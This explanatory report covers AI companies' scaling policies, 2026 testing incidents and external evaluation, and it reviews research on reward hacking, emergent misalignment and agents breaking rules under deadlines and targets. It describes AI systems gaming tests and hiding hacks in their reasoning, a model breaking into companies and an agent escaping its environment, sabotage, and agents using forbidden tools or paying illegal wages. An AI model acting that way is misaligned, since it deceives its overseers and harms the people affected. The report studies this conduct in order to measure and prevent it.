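Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic replaced the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

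Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

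Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had done less than it had hoped. It also said that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to provide, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

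Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. It would delay for as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or if automation has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also makes commitments for cases where it is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

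A company three months ahead of its competitors can use some of that time for tests and still release first. But the pressure to hurry is strongest when companies are level, and then the promise based on a lead does not apply. Anthropic must also judge the size of its own lead, and it would be the one to lose out if it decided that the lead was large.

The old promise had a weakness too, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but preferred an open change to a silent breach just before a release. Anthropic fears pausing while careless rivals carry on, but acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It gave up the promise before finding out whether a pause would lead rivals to slow down too.

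Version 3.0 did make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose. If its case depends largely on those risks, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible officer can approve it themselves.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed their work for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag the break-in. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests it ran without its usual monitoring. Staff at both companies had prepared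 hacking tests without making sure the tests could not reach real targets.

| Delay in 2026 | What had happened first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | The three break-ins |
| OpenAI paused training again in September | Another agent had escaped its test environment |
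| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to its authorised task |

OpenAI itself announced its August pause, and Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August. The account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed on 28 September.

Three of the four delays followed an incident. The companies can therefore accept a large delay penalty, but it took real break-ins to make them do so. Flight crews' behaviour after the Bedford crash showed that a frightening incident does not reliably improve checking.

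If the report is accurate, the shelved release is the best example of a test working as intended. OpenAI found a fault in a model before the public could use it and gave up the launch date. But it did this after two incidents in three months, when politicians and journalists were watching closely, so nobody can tell whether the same result would have stopped a launch in 2025.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests of Astra over the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI published this the day after reaching the conclusion, while the model was still unreleased. Under its 2025 framework, the company had to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It later confirmed that Astra met the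 critical threshold and released it with stronger protections.

SecureBio had its four days with this same model. Its tests covered biology, and OpenAI's warning was about hacking, so the short window did not affect tests of the most worrying risk. The case still shows that an outside evaluator can be rushed even when the company has publicly described a model as unusually dangerous.

Public cases like these give an incomplete picture. A company may add two weeks of testing, or launch on time over a tester's objections, without disclosing it.

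### Testing before internal use

The break-ins also exposed a gap in testing done just before release, because companies use new models internally for weeks or months before the public can. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing were potentially a factor in some of the incidents, but he did not say which incidents.

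OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a new "blocking" evaluation, which a model must go through before staff can use it internally. If time runs out before the test is finished, internal use is delayed. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a model can go ahead without a deep dive if nobody asks for one, so omitting that check has the same effect as passing it.

Even when a safety check can block a release, the people who run it may be under pressure because hundreds of colleagues may be waiting for the new model. They could shorten the test or lower the pass mark. OpenAI could guard against this by recording every change to the test and having someone outside the project approve it.

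### A minimum testing period

If only one company gave evaluators 20 business days, it would risk losing customers to faster rivals, which is the problem Anthropic describes. Requiring every company to do so would remove most of that risk, because none would gain by allowing fewer days. The limit on Boeing's production similarly took away much of the reward for hurrying.

Companies could still game the testing period by starting it before the model is finished. A developer might hand over an early version on the first day and change it substantially in the third week, so that evaluators spent most of their time on a different model. The rule would have to specify which version they test and which changes restart the period. Evaluators also need suitable access, including a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, they may spend the 20 days measuring how often the model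 refuses.

Longer testing would need more testers. NPR reports that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. An evaluator that spends 20 days on each model instead of four can cover only a fifth as many with the same staff. Governments could deal with this by reserving the full period for models much more capable than any already released.

Better test methods may not make testing faster. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised tests that judge a model by its answer to a single question, because the model may refuse at first but comply after several follow-ups. According to Business Standard, the company recommended simulating long conversations and involving specialists such as psychologists and biologists. Using one AI system to play the user and another to mark the answers saves time. But Anthropic warned that AI markers can miss harmful information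 and favour longer responses, so people still have to check a sample of the marks.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could also start earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to give evaluators "employee-like access", and in mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested too. Evaluators who work inside a company do not have to wait until a model is nearly finished, and may be able to check how staff use it before release.

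Outside evaluators may also come to depend on the company they evaluate. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Accenture could still report honestly, but a harsh report might damage a more valuable contract. The Boeing employee who was allegedly pressed to approve an aircraft faced a similar conflict.

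Refusing AI companies' money only partly removes a tester's conflicts of interest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it still has an incentive to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to unreleased models and free use of their products. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

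Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports. The reviewing organisation and the individual reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The overseeing trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, far longer than SecureBio had. But Anthropic shares the report with them up to a week after it goes to the board, so their comments may arrive too late to affect the decision.

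A public body could pay the evaluators instead. SecureBio is part of a group that won a European Commission contract to monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. The contract lasts three years, so the evaluators should not lose their next job over a critical finding about one model. This arrangement resembles the central pool that paid the auditors in Gujarat.

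### Audits required by law

NPR reported around the start of October 2026 that no law yet required AI companies to let outsiders evaluate their models, and that the EU's AI Act only recommended it. California, New York and the EU have instead begun to require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has written a separate governance framework to fit the Californian and European rules. A company can meet these publication requirements and still give an outside evaluator only four days to test a model.

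Evaluators have no legal right to test, so they have to accept what companies offer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In late September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary.

OpenAI supports a stronger proposal, the FRONTIER Act. This US House bill would require leading developers to let outside evaluators into their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes two other ideas. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release, and Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. A rival would have a strong incentive to look for faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them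 to delay a competitor.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in the same article that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix the faults that evaluators find, and she wants agreed standards of measurement and a clear division of responsibility. She fears that evaluation could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

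A law would also have to specify what happens if the evaluator runs out of time. If the company can release its model after 20 days regardless, an unfinished audit has the same effect as a pass, and the company gains by answering questions slowly. If the company must wait for the audit to finish, it has a reason to hand over the model early and cooperate, but a slow or overcautious evaluator could delay the release of a harmless model for months. One compromise would let evaluators extend the period by a fixed number of days if they publicly explain which test they have not finished and why.

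## What AI systems learn when training rewards speed or test scores

An evaluator who has 20 days with a model can find out how it behaves, but much of that behaviour comes from the scores its developers used in training. In reinforcement learning, the score, or reward, has a role similar to a worker's pay. The system can learn to skip the same checks as a worker, even though it doesn't fear a reprimand or get tired towards the end of a shift.

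Rewards in training change the AI system itself, and the habits they form can last after the scoring stops. A bonus for speed, by contrast, changes what a mechanic gains by skipping a check, but she can still do the check out of professional pride.

### What a crash costs in points

Suppose developers are training a delivery vehicle that can take a safe route in 100 seconds or a fast one in 80, with a 1% risk of crashing on the fast route. They deduct 1 point per second and C points for a crash. The vehicle loses 100 points on the safe route and an average of 80 + 0.01 × C points on the fast one, so the two routes score equally when C is 2,000.

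| Penalty for a crash | Safe route | Fast route | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | Fast |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | Fast |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 100 | 130 | Safe |

With a crash penalty of 1,000 points, a system that learned to minimise its average points per trip would still take the fast route every time and crash about once in 100 trips. That penalty is ten times the total for a whole safe trip. But each second adds 1 point, so any penalty below 2,000 makes a crash count for less than 33 minutes of delay, which few developers would agree to if asked directly.

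The break-even crash penalty is the time saved multiplied by the time penalty per second, divided by the crash risk. If the developers double the time penalty to make the vehicle faster, the break-even value rises from 2,000 to 4,000, and an unchanged crash penalty of 3,000 is no longer enough.

The system also has to experience crashes to learn from them. If it tries the fast route only 50 times in training, there is about a 60% chance that it never crashes, and then the size of the penalty makes no difference. A crew that has repeatedly taken shortcuts without incident is in a similar position.

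### How much crashing a reward function allows

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this calculation into a test for reward functions, the formulas that assign points. They compared three outcomes: the car stays parked, completes its trip, or crashes halfway. They then looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

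score for staying parked = p × score for a completed trip + (1 − p) × score for a crash

In an invented example, a car scores 0 for staying parked, 10 for completing a 10 km trip and −90 for crashing. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when the car completes 90% of its trips, or nine for each crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, that is one crash every 95 km. A car that crashed every 100 km would therefore score better than one that stayed parked.

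Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and were able to analyze the reward functions in nine. Seven gave a higher score for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest would have rewarded a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

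Developers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low, because a car that is still learning crashes often and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as it improves. Both would take more work than the usual method. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until they were satisfied with the car's driving, which shows little about how it would drive elsewhere.

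The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers also used proxy measures, giving points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, so a car would lose points for moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the system is at fault when it has correctly followed a bad formula. Their objection is reasonable for the cars, because the developers' formulas in effect rewarded crashes. The term fits better when a system breaks an instruction given in words.

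### Training on tests that a program can game

Developers often train a coding model by running automated tests on each program it writes and rewarding the model when the program passes. The tests are a proxy for whether the program works. If a program can pass without doing its job, training can reinforce whatever behavior led to the pass.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) rewarded four freely available models mainly for passing a test system with known weaknesses. They also checked the models' programs with a stricter system that did not affect the reward. In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and, depending on the run, either asked the model to exploit them or forbade it. In all four models, the pass rate on the weak tests rose while the pass rate on the strict tests stayed near zero.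 Forbidding the models from exploiting the weaknesses delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it.

In another version, the models had learned about the weaknesses from documents in earlier training, and their instructions did not mention reward hacking. All four still learned to hack the reward. In their written reasoning, two of the models left out the hack or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time. The other two did so nearly every time, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment.

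These models were fairly small and the problems were chosen to be hard, so trying to solve them properly rarely earned any reward. A stronger model on easier problems would earn more reward for programs that solve the problem, and might have less to gain from gaming the tests.

Comparisons between finished models support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates from 0%, for two Claude models, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that did not have the same reinforcement learning and had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that the training caused the difference, but one pair of models is not enough to establish it.

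### ImpossibleBench

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using tests that an agent could pass only by cheating. The researchers took tasks from two established collections and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function rejects 7. Under the instructions given to the agent, the description took priority over the tests, so any pass was a violation.

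One collection had 103 short programming problems and the other had 349 repairs to large software projects. The researchers made two versions of each task. In one, they changed a single expected result, and in the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the large-project tasks with a single changed result, but only 2.9% of the equivalent short problems. On large-project tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, though newer Claude models had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

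The wording of the instructions mattered a lot on short problems and much less on large projects. All versions told the agent not to change the tests, and the strictest also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

| Violation rate with contradictory tests | Looser instructions | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% |
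| Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | 55% | 50% |

Letting agents stop work and flag a faulty task for a person worked better on large projects. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Daihatsu's testers had no such option, because employees who reported a problem still had to meet the deadline.

ImpossibleBench gives agents tests they cannot pass honestly, so every pass means the agent cheated. Its results are weak evidence of how often agents game tests they could pass honestly. Because it examines finished models, it also cannot show that the training reward caused the cheating.

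### What else a model learns along with reward hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers told models about some reward hacks, either in their instructions or through invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where the hacks worked. The models learned to use the hacks, and they also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to getting code to pass, such as by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others.

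If this holds generally, a flawed test in training causes a much bigger problem than a few bad programs. Outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's models or training system, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They report the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

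The reward hacking was easy to reproduce. When the instructions described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. When the models had information about the hacks only from documents, two of the four did the same.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. In the runs with documents, the models that learned to hack gave misaligned responses in about 6% to 13% of cases on average. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65% in one run and 15% in another. Two models had become more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reward hacking, so the documents may explain part of the result.

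Reward hacking can spread to other misconduct under some conditions, but nobody has yet identified those conditions. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the spread depends partly on how strongly training keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. Anthropic's training may also differ in some way that affects the spread.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks for this estimate and normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure.

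In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
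| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting cheating as success overstates that ability. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

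OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that in coding work the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although it describes the absolute rates as low. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was open enough to detect, but warned that a later model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, a hospital whose error reports fall can't tell from that alone whether staff are making fewer errors or reporting fewer of them.

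OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Agents that could have ignored the shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would game a score when they didn't have to. Agents had to build a statistical model from a table of data. Each task contained a pattern that raised the score on a public test set but did not exist in a hidden one. Two of the three kinds of task also contained a genuine pattern. The third kind had no genuine pattern, and the honest answer was to report that.

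In every run, the agent was asked to raise its public score, and in half of them it was also told not to use methods that would fail on new data.

| Share of runs with reward hacking | Asked only to raise the score | Also told to avoid invalid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
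| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The figures in the middle column are open to dispute because an agent asked only for a high score arguably did what the researchers requested. That objection does not apply to the right-hand column, where the average was still 54%. In a large majority of their runs with reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed in their written work that they had noticed the shortcut or doubted the method. Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in some runs. Among runs where it recorded at least one, its rate was 46.8%.

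Anthropic's models had a reward hacking rate of zero on one benchmark and over 70% on another within a few months. They were different versions, but the tasks differed far more. A model's reward hacking rate means little without the task and instructions that produced it.

### Hidden tests as a remedy

The simplest defence is to score the system on tests it cannot see. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut violations to near zero, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped only some violations.

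Showing agents some tests and hiding others may work better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined the same features as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The pass rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests.

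The researchers, who work at the company Weco AI, go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is what you would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs in complicated programs. The difference may not matter to someone buying the software, since it doesn't work either way, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to fix the reward or build a more capable model.

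Giving agents more steps to improve their work did not reliably shrink the gap, and in some settings the gap grew. Extra time helps a mechanic who wants to finish her checks, but an agent working towards a visible score can use it to raise that score.

Hidden tests change what a system learns only if developers include them in the training reward and the tests catch enough shortcuts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that on very long coding tasks, attempted shortcuts used 5% to 45% as much text as honest work. A developer who penalizes length to make a model faster therefore raises the reward for shortcuts relative to honest work. For example, if a pass earns 100 points and the penalty is proportional to length, a shortcut a fifth as long as honest work loses a fifth as many points.

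| Way of working | Passes visible tests | Charge for length | Average score, visible tests only | Average score if hidden tests catch 80% of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortcut | 90% | 6 | 84 | 12 |

In this case, honest work scores better than shortcuts only if hidden tests catch more than 60% of the shortcuts. Without the length penalty, catching just over a third would be enough. Rewarding both speed and test scores can therefore cause problems even when either reward looks tolerable alone.

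Strong tests can keep shortcuts from being rewarded. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents attempted shortcuts on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, and none of the attempts earned any reward. But Prasad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that repeated scoring against the same hidden data gradually reveals it, so developers need a supply of new tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could see and change their tests, and it leaves open whether models would find other ways to game tests they cannot see.

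### Changing the instructions used in training

Developers will miss some flaws in their tests, so they have also looked for ways to limit the damage when a model learns to exploit one. One method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training instructions a sentence that asks for the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains that if the model behaves badly because the instructions requested it, it may not learn to do so unprompted. Developers leave the sentence out when people use the model.

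That paper tested the method only on models that learned by copying example answers. Anthropic's study of reward hacking applied the method to reinforcement learning and reported that it reduced the wider misbehaviour. The method is less effective against reward hacking itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

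A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that models trained this way behaved well by default, but the unwanted behaviour returned when an instruction told them they were evil. Some instructions that merely mentioned writing code had the same effect to a lesser degree. A company that sells a coding model could not rule out such instructions.

Where developers put the permission also matters. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to implant the reassuring context through training documents instead of instructions. Models trained on the documents learned reward hacking faster and then showed more misalignment than models given the context in their instructions. Inoculation prompting is worth using as a second defence, but developers who use it instead of better tests will still get programs that don't work.

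### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them. OpenAI's confessions training, which Joglekar and colleagues described in 2025, is meant to reward honesty without adding an incentive to hide misconduct. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises it, the model first answers the task and then writes a separate confession about how it did so. Developers reward the confession for honesty, separately from the task reward.

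Suppose a model gains 10 points by gaming a test. If the model lost those points for admitting it, training would favour staying silent. Under confessions training, the model keeps the 10 points and can earn, say, another 5 for an accurate confession. Non-punitive reporting gives pilots and nurses a similar reason to speak up.

This arrangement doesn't discourage gaming, because the model keeps the reward it gained. But developers can use the confessions to find and fix faulty tests.

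*Split Personality Training* reports that OpenAI's method rarely missed misconduct, but what that means depends on which tasks are counted. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 tasks and admits it in 6 of them, it conceals misconduct in 4% of all tasks but in 40% of the tasks where it misbehaved. Anyone relying on confessions to catch misconduct needs the second figure.

Developers also need to know what the model did before they can reward an honest confession. They can check this in training, where they built the tasks, but confessions would be most useful where nobody can check. Some evidence suggests that the habit carries over. After another team trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, the models also admitted to hidden objectives in harder tests.

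A model's confession can be wrong even when the model isn't trying to deceive. Hu and colleagues found that one of their models could identify a reward hack in general but described its own use of the same hack as a way to prevent reward hacking. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct from a description of a situation. Their direct answers had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. Confessions may be more accurate, because reporting on a task just completed is easier than predicting conduct.

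Models can also admit to things they have not learned to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. This was not a direct test of OpenAI's confessions training, but it shows why developers should score false admissions as well as missed ones. If they rewarded every admission, a model could earn the reward by confessing to everything, and staff would have to investigate each claim to find the real faults.

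## How AI agents behave when given deadlines and performance targets

An AI agent's behavior depends on both its training and what it reads while it works. A company might tell it to answer every customer within ten minutes, or show it a dashboard of missed targets. Meeting or missing these targets has no consequences for the agent, but agents in several experiments broke more rules when their instructions contained a deadline, a target or a warning.

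Jiang and Tang (2026) point out in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that an agent can break a clear rule that it has understood, because following the rule would mean failing the task. This differs from reward hacking learned in training, which results from a flaw in the developers' scoring.

### The standard experiment

Researchers give an agent a task and a rule, run it many times, and record the share of runs in which it breaks the rule (the violation rate). They then repeat the runs with a deadline, a target or a warning added. If nothing else has changed, the difference between the two rates is the effect of the pressure.

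Suppose an agent that pays suppliers must check each invoice against an order, and it skips the check in 10 of 100 runs without a deadline and in 25 of 100 runs with one. The deadline explains only 15 percentage points of the 25% violation rate. A study that ran the agent only with a deadline could measure the 25% rate but not how much of it the deadline caused.

### Tasks with no permitted way to finish

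*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves or acquiring resources without permission). In each task, two tools could in principle finish the job. The instructions forbade one and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the researchers told the agent that the fault was in the system behind the tool, so that it would not waste time debugging.

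The agent then received up to twelve messages urging it to finish, each stronger than the last and from increasingly senior people. All six kinds of pressure, including time, money and scarce resources, made agents more likely to use the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the researchers' measure of how often a model chose that tool.

Some of the models' caution depended on the tools' names. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the forbidden tools had alarming names, such as one about forcing "privilege escalation", and 59.3% when they had bland ones. The tools' functions and the warnings about them were the same in both cases.

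Repeated messages can raise the violation rate even if their wording has no effect. A run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool, and each message before then gives it another chance to do so. An agent with a constant 5% chance of breaking the rule after each message would break it in 46% of runs by the twelfth message. A comparison with runs that apply no pressure is therefore fair only if those runs give the agent as many chances.

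Jiang and Tang also included tasks that no agent could finish within the rules. In one, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. After checking every train, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". When the request did not stress urgency, it instead replied that no permitted route was available.

These tasks are poor evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because agents can usually finish ordinary work within the rules. The tasks are still fair, since the agent could always have stopped and explained the problem.

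### Stronger models and better excuses

Jiang and Tang adapted three existing tests, in which agents plan travel, use websites and call software tools, and added a medical scenario. An AI checker recorded the share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step. GPT-4o then read the agents' written reasoning and scored, from 0 to 5, how elaborately they justified breaking a rule.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Relative fall | Justification score |
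|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 24% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 28% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 8% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 32% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 23% | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline in safety because stronger models build arguments for breaking rules. The scores do show that stronger models wrote more elaborate justifications, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still kept more rules under high pressure than the weaker models did. Their rule-keeping fell by more percentage points partly because it started higher, and the falls relative to each model's starting level show no clear link with ability. Sehwag and colleagues likewise found that a model's general ability had little to do with its tendency to choose forbidden tools.

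Jiang and Tang also asked GPT-4o to criticise its own plans before acting. With self-criticism, the share of rules it kept fell by 18.0 points under pressure, compared with 16.6 points without it. This shows that reflection did not help, but the difference is too small to support their interpretation that it makes things worse.

Breaking rules did not always help agents complete tasks. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, which is consistent with it breaking rules to get results. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules but completed fewer tasks, so at least some of its violations did not help.

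### Violations nobody asked for

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in which an agent did a job such as managing investments, setting wages or selling on an online platform. Many of the rules the agent was supposed to follow came from real regulations, such as minimum wage laws. The researchers wrote three versions of the decisions. The agent had only a performance target in the first, the user asked it to break the rule in the second, and someone else in the scenario, such as a manager, pressed it to do so in the third.

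When given only a target, the eight models broke the rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions. Six of them broke the rules more often when the user asked for a violation, but the opposite happened with one investment rule. Given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit on a single investment in more than 90% of their actions. When the user asked the models to exceed it, none of the eight did. An explicit request probably alerts a model that a rule is at stake in a way that a target does not.

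The figures of 10.1% to 29.5% do not measure how much the target added, because every version included a target. They also include privacy breaches and discrimination, such as offering a woman a lower salary than an otherwise identical male candidate, which may have little to do with the target.

Ling and colleagues also calculated violation rates only from cases where the agent acted. If an agent declines to act in 60 of 100 cases, acts legally in 30 and illegally in 10, its violation rate by their method is 25% rather than 10%. This makes the three versions harder to compare, since an agent may decline more often when someone asks for something illegal.

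In December 2025, Li, Fung and colleagues published a benchmark that separated violations an agent was ordered to commit from violations that only an incentive encouraged. Ling and colleagues credit it as the only earlier work to come close to studying incentive-driven violations, but object that its design did not separate the effect of the incentive from that of the task's difficulty.

### Targets that rise past the legal limit

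Ling and colleagues ran longer, 30-round simulations to measure the added effect of a target. Agents remembered earlier rounds, and the target rose every ten rounds for one group and stayed fixed for the other.

| Average share of actions that broke the rule | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment limit, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Minimum wage, rising target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
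| Either rule, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents broke the investment limit only after the target had risen beyond what a permitted trade could achieve. In the wage scenario, the final target was a labour cost of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. No agent paid an illegal wage before this final target was set, although the target had already tightened once.

So a demanding target did not cause violations here while the agent could still meet it legally. This fits the inequality from the start of this report, since breaking a rule gains nothing if keeping it also gets the result. Part of the objection to impossible tasks also fails, because employers sometimes set targets that nobody can meet properly, as Daihatsu did with its development schedules. These simulations show what agents may do in that position.

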